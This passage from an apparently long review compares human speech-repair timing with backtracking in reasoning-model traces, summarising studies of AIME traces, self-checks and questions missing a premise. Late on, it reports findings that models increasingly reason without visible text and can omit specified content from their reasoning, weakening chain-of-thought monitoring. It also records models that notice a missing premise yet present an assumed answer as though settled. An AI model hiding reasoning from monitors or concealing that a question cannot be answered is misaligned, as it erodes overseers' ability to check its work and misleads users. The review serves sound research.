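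Nooteboom and Quené conclude from the shape of the distribution that people rarely or never repair a sound error silently while speaking, unless they do it by some entirely different process. If speakers often stopped before the wrong word came out, those errors would go unrecorded and the distribution would be cut off on the left at zero, but it was almost complete. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which people seemed to suppress rude phrases before saying them. Nooteboom and Quené leave open the possibility that silent repairs are more common for errors of grammar or meaning.

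If they are right about sound errors, a speaker who says "v- horizontal" may have stopped as fast as a person can. Speakers who run on for 200 milliseconds after an error haven't necessarily waited for a repair to be ready.

### What happens when the repair is harder

Comparing repairs that need different amounts of planning is the clearest way to test whether speakers stop at once or wait until a repair is ready. Seyfeddinipur, Kita and Indefrey did this with 448 repairs in *How speakers interrupt themselves in managing problems in speaking* (2008). They separated major repairs, such as fresh starts, from minor ones, such as a corrected sound, and measured the time between stopping and resuming. A fresh start should need more planning, so speakers who plan during the pause should pause for longer before one. Speakers who wait should not need the longer pause, because they did the extra planning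 while talking. The researchers concluded that speakers stop when they are ready to produce the repair, and so put fluency ahead of accuracy. They inferred this from the pauses, because no recording shows when a speaker detected the problem.

Experimenters can get around this difficulty by creating the problem themselves. In *Concurrent processing of words and their replacements during speech* (Hartsuiker, Catchpole and colleagues, 2008), people named pictures that occasionally changed into different ones. The speaker then had to abandon the first name and say the second, producing utterances such as "mush- scooter" or "mushroom scooter". Speakers took longer to stop saying the first word when the new picture was hard to recognise because half of its outline was missing. In a second experiment, they only had to stop, without naming the new picture, and the missing outline made no difference.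 So the delay came from planning the new word and not from noticing the change.

This result contradicts the version of parallel planning in which stopping takes the same time however hard the repair is, but it doesn't show that speakers decided to wait. *How do speakers coordinate?* (Gambi, Cop and Pickering, 2015) describes two possible explanations. One is interference. Stopping and planning draw on the same limited mental resources, so finding the next word slows down a speaker who is trying to stop at once. The other, suggested by Tydgat and colleagues in 2011, is strategy. A speaker can carry on with words that are already planned, which takes little effort and leaves more for the repair. Tydgat and colleagues had found that people can stop very quickly after detecting trouble but don't always do so, which suggests some choice.

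Gambi and colleagues also compare the two picture experiments and report that people completed the first word 53.9% of the time when they had to name the new picture and 21.5% when they only had to stop. The original study did not test this difference statistically, but Gambi and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the task with pairs of students. In all these experiments, though, the first word was correct when the speaker chose it, and the situation changed afterwards. People may behave differently when the mistake is their own.

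*Monitoring speech production and comprehension* reports three experiments that provoked speech errors in Dutch speakers of English. The speakers took longer to stop after an error in English than after one in Dutch, at least when they broke off inside the word. The researchers suggest that they stopped later because finding a correction is harder in a second language. Slower detection does not seem to be the reason, because in separate tasks bilinguals working in English detected errors about as quickly as native speakers.

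The tongue twister results suggest the opposite. Nooteboom and Quené's speakers typically paused for 207 milliseconds before correcting a wrong consonant in the middle of a word, compared with 153 for a first consonant. Yet they stopped about equally soon after the wrong sound, at 164 and 181 milliseconds. Nooteboom and Quené think the corrections were slower because people pay less attention to the middle of a word. A separate experiment by Tydgat and colleagues suggests that they may instead have been slower because they started with the same sounds as the abandoned word, as in "pawij... parijs". On either explanation, slower repairs led to longer pauses but not later stops, as parallel planning predicts.

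These results suggest that people begin planning a repair before they stop, and that a difficult repair can delay the stop somewhat, but few people seem to wait until the repair is completely ready. In Plug and Carter's recordings, 84% of corrections came after a measurable pause. In the tongue twisters, the figure was over 90%, and some pauses lasted a second or more.

### Predictions for a reasoning trace

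To apply the hypotheses to a reasoning model, we need counterparts for the two intervals. The cutoff is the token where the model leaves its old line of reasoning, and the repair begins with the first token of the corrected content. A model generates text continuously, so any pause between the two consists of text, such as "Wait, let me check that."

In the earlier example, a model pricing 17 boxes of 24 pencils wrote 398 instead of 408. The hypotheses predict different traces from that point:

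| | Stops on detection | Waits for a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model breaks off | In the middle of a step | At the end of a step |
| What it writes next | A search for the right value | The right value, straight away |
| Invented example | "398 × 5 is, wait, 398 looks low. Let me try 17 × 20 first." | "398 × 5 = 1,990 cents. Actually, 17 × 24 = 408, so the total is $20.40." |
| Effect of a harder correction | A longer search after the break | A longer run on the old line before it |
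| When a probe could first read "408" from the hidden state | After the break | Before the break |

If a model works on the correction while it is still writing, it should stop mid-step and sometimes already have the right value.

An experimenter could adapt the degraded-picture experiment by planting errors that are equally easy to spot but not equally easy to fix. "17 × 24 = 407" and "1,743 × 2,486 = 4,333,097" are each one too low, and both are recognizably wrong because a product with an even factor can't be odd. The second takes far more work to correct, so a model that waits for a repair should carry on for longer after it. However, the model might spot the error in the smaller product by redoing the multiplication instead, which would make detection unequal. The experiment therefore also needs a condition like Hartsuiker and colleagues' second one, in which the model only has to flag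 the error. If the model flags both errors equally soon but backtracks later from the one in the larger product, the extra delay must come from the correction.

Resampling allows a test that can't be run on people. An experimenter could cut the trace at successive points after the error, add "Wait, 17 × 24 =" at each cut, and generate many continuations. If the model gave the correct answer, 408, just as often right after the error as just before the point where it originally began to correct itself, then the delay wasn't caused by an inability to produce the correction.

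### Where the comparison fails

Speakers carry on after an error partly because they need time to react and stop talking. A model can write "Wait" as its next token as soon as something in its computation favours a change of course, so reaction time can't explain why a model would continue for another 130 tokens after writing that a number looks low.

Tokens also aren't equivalent to milliseconds, because a person can think during a silence, while a model computes only as it produces tokens. A repair without a pause is therefore weaker evidence of advance preparation in a model than in a person. A model that writes "Actually, 17 × 24 = 408" could have worked out the product while producing those tokens. An immediate repair would be stronger evidence if the correction needed many steps, since the model would have had less chance to do all the work while writing it.

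Waiting may also make it harder for speakers to recall the right word. In earlier work, Nooteboom and Quené found that corrections took about 200 milliseconds longer to begin after late detection, which they attribute to the right word fading from memory. A model's input still contains the question and the wrong step, so the model doesn't have to repair an error quickly to avoid this kind of loss.

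Finally, speakers time their repairs partly for other people. In the experiment with pairs, Gambi and colleagues found that speakers were more likely to finish saying the old picture's name when their partner was about to name the new picture than when nobody was. A model writing a trace has no partner waiting to speak and no awkward silence to avoid, so the main reason for waiting doesn't apply.

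Reasoning models learned to write from text that people wrote for readers, and writers usually finish a sentence before they correct it. A model might put "Actually" at the start of a new sentence for that reason alone, whether or not it had a repair ready. Levelt had a similar problem with speakers who stopped at the ends of phrases. Stopping between steps is therefore weak evidence that a model was waiting for a repair. Stronger evidence would be that the model continued for longer when the correction was harder, because a habit of finishing sentences would not explain that difference.

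## Timing course changes in naturally written traces

The simplest way to study how reasoning models change course is to let them work undisturbed and then read what they wrote. Researchers can do this with thousands of traces, recording where each backtrack falls and whether the final answer was right, to learn what tends to go with backtracking. But they can't measure the delay between the model noticing a problem and changing course, because they can't see when it noticed and often don't know where the error was.

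### 6,000 traces from 60 problems

*The Shape of Overthinking*, by Navid Rezazadeh and Arash Gholami Davoodi, takes the closest look at timing. It analyses 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American maths competition for high-school students. The model got the 2024 problems right in 73.2% of attempts and the 2025 problems in 64.5%. Its traces averaged about 9,200 words.

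To find the backtracks, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi treated every non-empty line of a trace as a segment. They then ran Qwen3-8B again, with its reasoning mode off, to label each segment "continue", "stall", "backtrack" or "exit" and give a confidence for each label. They used the confidence in "backtrack", from 0 to 100, as a severity score and counted a segment as a backtrack if its score reached a chosen threshold. A lot of ordinary checking counts as backtracking at a threshold of 10, and few backtracks remain at 70. Most of the useful results come from thresholds between 20 and 60.

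In one trace, a line ending in "Let me check" scored 15. The model then concluded, with a question mark, that an equation had no solution (60), and wrote that this contradicted a theorem (60). Next it wrote "Wait, wait, maybe my error is in the initial steps" (70) and worked out where the mistake must be (60). With a threshold of 50, the last four lines count as four backtracks, though most readers would probably call them one change of course.

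The first backtrack usually came earlier in traces that ended in a correct answer:

| Problems and threshold | Median position in correct traces | Median position in wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 20 to 40 | about 2,000 words | about 3,000 words |
| AIME 2025, 20 to 40 | about 1,700 words | about 2,500 words |
| AIME 2024, 50 to 60 | about 2,500 words | about 3,500 words |
| AIME 2025, 50 to 60 | about 2,100 words | about 3,500 words |

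However, wrong traces were also much longer, with a median of 14,898 words on AIME 2024, compared with 5,752 for correct ones. The first backtrack came about a third of the way through a typical correct trace but only a fifth of the way through a typical wrong one, so it's misleading to say simply that wrong traces start backtracking late. The figures do rule out the idea that an early backtrack is a bad sign in itself. At thresholds of 20 to 40, between 93% and 96% of correct traces contained at least one backtrack.

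The difference between correct and wrong traces was larger near the end. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi divided each trace into 20 equal parts. In the last part of the AIME 2024 traces, 4% to 5% of segments in correct traces were backtracks, compared with 21% to 25% in wrong ones. Length can't fully explain this gap, because these are rates per segment at the same relative position. But the gap may exist partly because a model that has settled on an answer spends its last few hundred words writing it up, while a model that has found nothing convincing is still revising.

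### Bursts of backtracking

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also examined whether backtracks occur alone or in bursts. They put two successive backtracks in the same burst if the second started within 500 words of the first.

Suppose a trace has backtracks starting at words 900, 1,200, 1,650, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,300. The gaps are 300, 450, 2,350, 3,000 and 300 words, which gives three bursts: {900, 1,200, 1,650}, {4,000} and {7,000, 7,300}. The backtracks at 900 and 1,650 are 750 words apart, but they share a burst because the one at 1,200 links them. The burst statistics for this trace are:

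| Statistic | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts with two or more backtracks | {900, 1,200, 1,650} and {7,000, 7,300} | 2 |
| Share of backtracks inside those bursts | (3 + 2) / 6 | 0.83 |
| Backtracks per burst | 6 / 3 | 2 |
| Size of the largest burst | max(3, 1, 2) | 3 |

A trace with backtracks only at words 900 and 4,000 would have values of 0, 0, 1 and 1.

At thresholds of 20 to 40, correct AIME 2024 traces averaged 1.8 to 1.9 bursts of two or more backtracks, while wrong traces averaged 4.7 to 4.8. These bursts contained about 70% to 73% of the backtracks in correct traces and more than 92% of those in wrong traces. The paper interprets an isolated repair as healthy and repeated clusters as a sign of unstable reasoning.

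Much of the difference in the number of bursts between correct and wrong traces comes from the greater length of wrong traces. At a threshold of 20, dividing the average number of bursts by the median length gives a rough rate of 0.33 bursts per 1,000 words for correct traces and 0.32 for wrong ones. At a threshold of 50, the rates are 0.21 and 0.27, so some difference remains for more severe backtracks. Wrong traces also had more than three times as many bursts starting in their last twentieth, but that stretch was about 2.6 times as long as in correct traces.

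The pattern holds beyond Qwen3-8B. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi repeated the analysis with Qwen3.5-9B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, and added a larger set of olympiad maths problems and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Wrong traces had more bursts in all 12 combinations of model and problem set, even when the maximum gap was 250 or 1,000 words instead of 500. But wrong traces were also longer in all 12 combinations. The difference in bursts was smallest on the science questions, where Qwen3-8B averaged 0.77 in correct traces and 1.05 in wrong ones.

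On AIME 2024, bursts were no better than length for picking out failing traces, which suggests that they don't reveal trouble that length misses. Discarding every trace longer than 10,000 words removed 39% of the traces and raised accuracy from 73.2% to 82.9%. A filter that used only bursts removed 47% and raised accuracy to 77.8%.

Bursts were even less useful early in a trace. When the filter used only the first 2,000 words of each trace, the traces it kept were 73.5% correct, almost the same as with no filter. At 5,000 words, the figure was only 68.2%, which is worse than keeping every trace. The paper presents these results as a success because they beat a rule that keeps only traces that had finished by that point, but this is a weak baseline because hardly any trace finishes within 2,000 words. Statistical tests did show that bursts add some information to a plain count of backtracks.

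### How often models change course

Almost every trace in the AIME data contains a backtrack, yet *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found a change of strategy in only 6.31% of more than a million traces. That study used different models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1-8B. It trained them for up to 1,000 steps with rewards for good answers and sampled traces throughout the training. These models had much less training in long reasoning than Qwen3-8B.

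They also used a much stricter definition. A trace had to contain a cue such as "wait" or "actually", and GPT-4o had to agree that the model had switched strategies. Correcting an arithmetic slip would not necessarily count. For DeepSeek-R1, the same method gave a rate of at most 0.25% according to the paper's text but 4.96% according to one of its tables, so the paper's figure for a full-scale reasoning model is uncertain.

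*Self-Verification Dilemma* has a much higher figure because it covers every kind of reflection and counts steps instead of traces. GPT-5 labelled the steps in maths traces from four models: Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. About a third or more of the steps often commented on the model's own reasoning. For all four models, the share was highest on MATH500, which is easier than AIME, so these models do not reflect more often just because a problem is harder.

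Soon after DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025, people reading its traces noticed that they could be repetitive. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) later described "rumination", in which the model kept returning to ways of framing a problem that it had already explored. Newer models may behave differently.

### "Wait" before and after the answer settles

A model can write "wait" when it is stuck or when it already has the answer. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, distinguished these uses by tracking how close the model was to the right answer. They compared two models built on Qwen2.5-32B and trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained on about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B on about 1,000.

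They cut each trace at successive points, prompted the model to answer immediately and recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer. For an answer with several digits, they multiplied the probability of each digit given the ones before it:

P(408) = P(4) · P(0 | 4) · P(8 | 40)

In traces that reached the correct answer, this probability tended to jump. Hwang and colleagues placed the jump where the average of the next four readings most exceeded the average of the previous four. For example, if the readings were 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90, the two averages would be 0.075 and 0.90, so the jump would fall between the fourth and fifth readings and its size would be 0.825.

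Hwang and colleagues called a "wait" before the jump in the answer's probability a rethink, and a "wait" after it a recall. Rethinks included phrases such as "Wait, but in this case", while recalls were more like "Wait, but let me double-check". In the DeepSeek model, both kinds clustered around the jump. The s1.1 model wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks as the DeepSeek model, and they were more spread out. A rethink in the DeepSeek model was about four times as likely as one in s1.1 to come shortly before a rise of more than 80% in the answer's probability. The researchers suggest that a model can learn to write "wait" from a few examples, but needs far more to learn when to write it.

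These labels depend only on position. A "wait" that introduces a pointless digression counts as a rethink if it comes before the jump, and a check that catches a late mistake counts as a recall if it comes after. The method also needs a jump towards the correct answer, so it can't classify the uses of "wait" in a trace that never gets there. That leaves out many interesting cases, because "wait" is more common in wrong traces. At the start of a paragraph, the DeepSeek model gave "wait" an average probability of 25.8% in wrong traces and 15.4% in correct ones.

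### How often a self-check finds an error

Most self-checks find nothing wrong. *Self-Verification Dilemma* used GPT-5 to sort reflective steps into those that reconsidered the strategy and those that rechecked an earlier result. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of the steps were rechecks, depending on the problem set, and 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the result. These ranges imply that between 2% and 9% of reflective steps were rechecks that found an error.

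The rate depends on how researchers collect the rechecks. The same team built a separate pool of 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems, leaving out any that GPT-5 couldn't classify. About 30% of the rechecks in this pool found or corrected an error.

Even the lower rate doesn't mean the checks are worthless, because a correct result has no error to find. The few checks that find something seem to matter. When the researchers interrupted every recheck they detected and told the model to move on, traces became 11% to 13% shorter, but average accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for QwQ-32B and 2.5 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

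Reasoning models sometimes question a step without any visible sign of trouble, which ordinary language models rarely do. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines traces from two Qwen3 models and two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 in which the model took a wrong path, corrected itself and reached the right answer. In 65% to 78% of these recoveries, the model responded to an explicit error, such as a contradiction or a failed check. In the rest, it went back because of doubt alone.

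Those doubts were often misplaced. When the models backtracked because of doubt alone, the trace was on a wrong path only 24.4% of the time on average, ranging from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for the smaller DeepSeek model. Kim and colleagues argue that even an unreliable doubt is useful because it can expose an error that would otherwise stay hidden. That's plausible, but to show that the doubts are better than random checks, we would also need to know how often the trace was on a wrong path when the model expressed no doubt.

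### Does late backtracking cause failure?

It's tempting to conclude from the AIME traces that models fail because they keep changing their minds. But hard problems could produce both late backtracking and wrong answers, even if neither affects the other. In this invented example, a model makes 100 attempts at an easy problem and 100 at a hard one:

| | Correct with late backtracking | Correct without late backtracking |
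|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 9 of 10 (90%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Hard problem | 12 of 60 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Both together | 21 of 70 (30%) | 89 of 130 (68%) |

Late backtracking makes no difference to accuracy on either problem. But when we pool the traces, those with late backtracking look less than half as likely to be correct, only because most of them come from the hard problem. The main figures for the AIME traces pool problems the same way.

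The most striking figure in *The Illusion of Insight* has a similar explanation. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, only 2.6% of traces with a change of strategy were correct, compared with 16.4% of those without one. The traces came from maths problems, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. The model almost never solved Rush Hour, but it changed strategy there far more often than on the other tasks. As a result, about 83% of the traces with a change came from Rush Hour, which helps explain their low accuracy.

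d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro could compare traces on the same problem only for maths. At one sampling setting, traces with a change of strategy were 11.8 percentage points less accurate overall, but only about 6 points less accurate after controlling for the problem. Across all settings, the gap shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3. Differences between problems therefore account for roughly half of the gap. For crosswords, traces with a change were 10.5 points more accurate than the rest in one table but 6.2 points less accurate in another.

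In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) compared traces that answered the same question, using ten models including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini and several Qwen3 and gpt-oss models. They generated 16 traces per question and measured how much of each consisted of review, defined as checking, restating or undoing earlier work. They then subtracted each question's average from both the amount of review and the accuracy, and correlated the differences. For most models, traces with more review than the question's average were less likely to be correct. Claude 3.7 showed the opposite pattern in maths, and some DeepSeek models did better with more review on easier questions.

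The share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning was a better predictor of accuracy. A larger share went with lower accuracy in all ten models, in both maths and science. But the position of the first failed step in the trace made almost no difference, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the timing of a backtrack matters in itself.

Comparing traces on the same problem controls for difficulty but not for a bad start. If one attempt sets up the equations correctly and another doesn't, the second will have more to correct and will also be more likely to fail. In that case the backtracking results from the bad start, and it might even improve the attempt's chances.

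Uncertainty is another possible common cause, so d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured it as entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability that the next token is v. H is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5. They averaged H over each trace. More uncertain traces were more likely to contain a change of strategy in crosswords, but less likely to in maths. Among the most uncertain fifth of maths traces, those with a change were 7.4 points less accurate, though the difference was not statistically reliable after controlling for the problem. Among the other four-fifths, those with a change were 22.9 points less accurate. So changes of strategy look worse when the model seems confident, but they don't clearly help when it is uncertain.

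To learn whether backtracking itself does harm, researchers have to change the traces. Feng and colleagues cut wrong traces by DeepSeek-R1 at the end of the first failed branch and let the model continue. It reached the right answer 20.9% of the time, compared with 29.4% when they removed the failed branch first. For the last failed branch, the figures were 9.7% with the branch and 23.8% without it. The model recovered less often with the failed attempt still in its input, as momentum would predict.

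Some of the gain in this test may arise because removing the branch also takes the model back to an earlier point in a trace known to have failed, where it had more options left. Removing an equally long stretch of sound reasoning would show how much of the gain comes from going back. Even if the failed attempt explains the whole gain, the harm comes from that attempt and not from the decision to abandon it.

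Other interventions suggest that backtracking often helps. Hwang and colleagues suppressed words that were more common in wrong traces, and the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. The list included "wait" and "alternatively", but also "if" and "in", so the test didn't isolate backtracking. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had Qwen2.5-1.5B retry maths problems with an added instruction to reconsider, which raised accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers but made 23,500 right ones wrong.

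### What the visible text leaves out

Keyword searches count routine checks as doubts and miss some real ones. Kim and colleagues found that "wait" appeared in 73% of the passages where a model expressed uncertainty about its reasoning, and "maybe" in 33%. A search for "wait" alone would therefore miss about a quarter of these passages.

A language model can take meaning into account when it labels segments, but it also makes errors. If 50 of 1,000 segments are real backtracks and a model labels 90% of both backtracks and other segments correctly, it will find 45 of the backtracks but also mislabel 95 other segments as backtracks. Most of the segments it labels as backtracks will then be false positives. Feng and colleagues found 90% agreement between their labeller and people, though the labeller rarely mistook progress for review. The severity scores for the AIME traces have not been checked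 against human ratings. Each model also scored its own traces, and Qwen3.5-9B gave mostly very low or very high scores, so a threshold of 50 means something different for each model.

Even with perfect labels, we couldn't tell when the model detected the problem. If the first backtrack comes at word 3,000, the error may have been at word 200 or word 2,950, and the model may have detected it at any point between the error and the backtrack. All of these studies also used questions with right answers, so they can't show how a model behaves when a question has none.

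A model can also change course without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that reasons entirely in its hidden states. On multiple-choice questions, its leading answer can be read from those states at each step. The paper counts a backtrack when one answer leads for at least three steps in a row, then another leads for at least three and becomes the final choice. This happened on 32% of questions, and accuracy was 34% higher on those than on the others. In 72% of the backtracks, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

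The most capable models still write out their reasoning, but they need to do so less and less. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

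One of AISI's tests measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. AIME allows an average of 12 minutes per problem, so GPT-6 Astra may be able to solve many AIME problems without writing any text in which a change of course could appear. 凤凰网科技 also reports that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

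This trend will probably continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that models reason better without written text when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some architectural changes have the same effect. Counts of visible backtracks in small open-weight models may therefore be a poor guide to how often a frontier model changes course, because a larger share of the frontier model's changes could happen before it writes anything.

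## Traces that state the problem and carry on

When the problem is in the question rather than the model's working, the trace often shows when the model noticed it. For example, "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" can't be answered unless a and b are specified, and reasoning models usually point this out within a few paragraphs. The notice-to-change delay starts there, but it often has no end because the model keeps looking for an answer and eventually gives one.

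### Questions with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, collected 990 questions that lack a premise, meaning a fact without which the question has either no valid answer or more than one. They built them in four ways:

| Source of the questions | Number | How the researchers made them unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Generated formulas | 50 | A program combined numbers, letters and operators, leaving at least one variable undefined |
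| SVAMP, primary-school word problems | 300 | They swapped questions between stories, so that a story about cookies ends by asking about pencils |
| GSM8K, harder school word problems | 582 | They removed one number from problems that had two or three |
| MATH500, competition problems | 58 | They picked suitable problems by hand and removed one necessary fact |

They checked the SVAMP and GSM8K questions by hand and discarded any that still had an answer. Then they tested seven reasoning models and five ordinary language models, all released by March 2025. GPT-4o read the last two paragraphs of each response and counted it as an abstention if the model had written there that the question lacked information.

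| Model | Tokens, original GSM8K questions | Tokens, GSM8K with a premise missing | Abstentions, GSM8K | Abstentions, formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% | 70.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B (ordinary) | 148 | 131 | 53.8% | 85.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% | 78.0% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% | 42.0% |

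The ordinary models wrote slightly less when a premise was missing. The reasoning models mostly wrote two to four times as much, and most of them abstained less often. OpenAI's o1 is an exception that the paper's general conclusion omits. It also wrote more, but it abstained slightly more often on GSM8K than any ordinary model.

Models also abstained less often when the gap was harder to spot. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 84% of the SVAMP questions, where the story and the question plainly don't match, but on only 4% of the competition problems. Even o1 abstained on only 31% of the competition problems.

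### How soon the doubt appears

A low abstention rate could mean that the models never noticed the gap. To find out, Fan and colleagues split the traces of four open models into paragraphs and had GPT-4o look for the first one expressing doubt that the question could be answered as written. Their In-Process Suspicion Rate is the share of traces with such a paragraph, and their First Suspicion Index is the average position of that first paragraph. GPT-4o's judgements were unstable, so the researchers ran each check three times.

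| Model and questions | Suspicion rate | First suspicion (paragraph) | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, GSM8K | 95.5% | 2.01 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 3.90 | 24.6% |
| s1.1-32B, GSM8K | 100% | 1.61 | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, formulas | 100% | 1.36 | 42.0% |
| s1.1-32B, formulas | 100% | 1.16 | 18.0% |
| QwQ-32B, formulas | 100% | 1.42 | 0% |

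DeepSeek-R1's responses to the GSM8K questions averaged 54 paragraphs, and about 96% of a typical response came after the first doubt, or about 3,100 tokens at roughly 60 tokens a paragraph. If every abstention followed a stated doubt, only 17% of the doubting traces (16.5 / 95.5) ended in abstention. QwQ-32B expressed doubt on every formula and never abstained.

These suspicion rates are probably too high. GPT-4o judged each paragraph separately, and under its instructions it could count a passing "maybe there's some context I'm missing" as suspicion. Fan and colleagues also give no suspicion rates for answerable questions. If s1.1-32B opened nearly every trace with this kind of doubt, even on answerable questions, its 100% rate would be weak evidence that it had noticed a problem.

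### One trace from start to finish

In some traces, though, the model clearly identifies what is missing. One question asked for the original price of a book, given only that it was last year's best-seller and that Kyle had paid $19.50 for it. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning took 39 paragraphs:

| Paragraph | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| 2 | The question gives no discount percentage, so "how can we calculate the original price?" |
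| 4 | If nothing more is known, "it's impossible to determine the original price" |
| 5 | Perhaps it should assume a discount, maybe 25%, but the problem doesn't specify one |
| 6 | Perhaps an earlier question gave the discount; as things stand, there is no way to work out the price |
| 8 | It re-reads the question and again finds no discount |
| 9 | It tries some algebra with a 20% discount and concludes that it can't proceed |
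| 39 | "The most plausible answer" is $26, assuming a 25% discount |

In most of the remaining printed paragraphs, the model tries other ideas, such as sales tax or a trick question. Its final answer calls 25% a common assumption and gives the price as $26, without mentioning that the price can't be determined. The doubt it stated in paragraph 2 therefore never led to a lasting change of course. GPT-4o, given the same question, said it needed the discount rate and offered to do the calculation if the user supplied it.

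The 25% discount that DeepSeek-R1 assumed for Kyle is the number the researchers had removed from the original GSM8K problem. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so the model may well have learned the problem during training. In some of the GSM8K failures, the model could therefore have given a remembered answer despite correctly judging that the question couldn't be answered. Memorization can't explain the failures on the newly generated formulas, where DeepSeek-R1 abstained even less often.

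### Questions the model recognises but does not ask

A model could also respond to a missing premise by asking for it. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, tested five reasoning models on 1,311 incomplete maths problems. Some problems lacked a premise, and others lacked a goal, for example stating only that a bicycle is travelling at 20 feet per minute. When given a problem with a missing premise and no further instructions, the models asked for information 19% to 34% of the time, depending on the model and the source of the problems. When instructed to ask if they needed to, they did so 44% to 56% of the time.

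Huang and colleagues could read the traces of two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Plus. In 19% to 28% of the cases where a premise was missing and the model failed to ask about it, the model had recognised in its trace that it needed to ask. In one of these cases, the model wrote "If I don't ask, I might give the wrong answer" and drafted a clarification question, but its final answer left out the question and gave a solution.

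This is much lower than the 95% suspicion rate for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, but Huang and colleagues used a stricter test. They counted a trace only if it showed the model recognising that it should ask, and in longer traces they checked only the first ten steps. In 74% to 81% of the failures, part of the model's reasoning dealt with the gap, for example by assuming a value for the missing premise. So in most failures the model seems to have registered the gap in some form and tried to fill it itself.

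Models failed differently when the problem was missing a goal. In more than 90% of those traces, the model made up a goal and solved for that, which left no contradiction to notice. Only 1% to 5% recognised a need to ask.

### Whether newer models do better

Two studies from 2026 repeated this kind of test on newer models, and the gap between noticing and stopping was still there. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often detection leads to abstention:

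abstention at detection = (traces that detect the gap and abstain) / (traces that detect the gap)

They combined Fan and colleagues' questions with others on history, science and medicine. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected the missing information in 52.9% of cases and abstained in 21.1%, so it abstained in about 40% of the cases where it detected the problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected it in 45.3% of cases and abstained in 18.6%, or 41% of those it detected. In a wider comparison that included closed models, abstention rates ranged from 18.6% to 41.4%.

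Much of the apparent improvement from DeepSeek-R1's 17% to 40% may come from the definition of detection. Gu and colleagues asked whether the response as a whole had detected missing conditions, which excludes many passing doubts and makes the denominator smaller. Their judge agreed with human annotators about 96% of the time, so their detection rates are more trustworthy than the earlier ones. Overall abstention, which doesn't depend on the definition of detection, was hardly better than for the open models on GSM8K in 2025.

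The extra length seems to have shrunk. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking averaged 2,839 tokens on questions with missing information, 7% more than the 2,659 it averaged on complete ones, although the two groups weren't matched question by question.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model, if it was, to abstain and stop reasoning as soon as possible. The traces on unanswerable questions were still at least as long as those on answerable ones. The models needed at most about the first quarter of a trace to identify the missing information, and the rest was mostly unnecessary.

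The same team gave some of the questions to people and analysed the responses of 83 of them. These participants spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and were better at recognising the unanswerable ones than any of the reasoning models were at abstaining.

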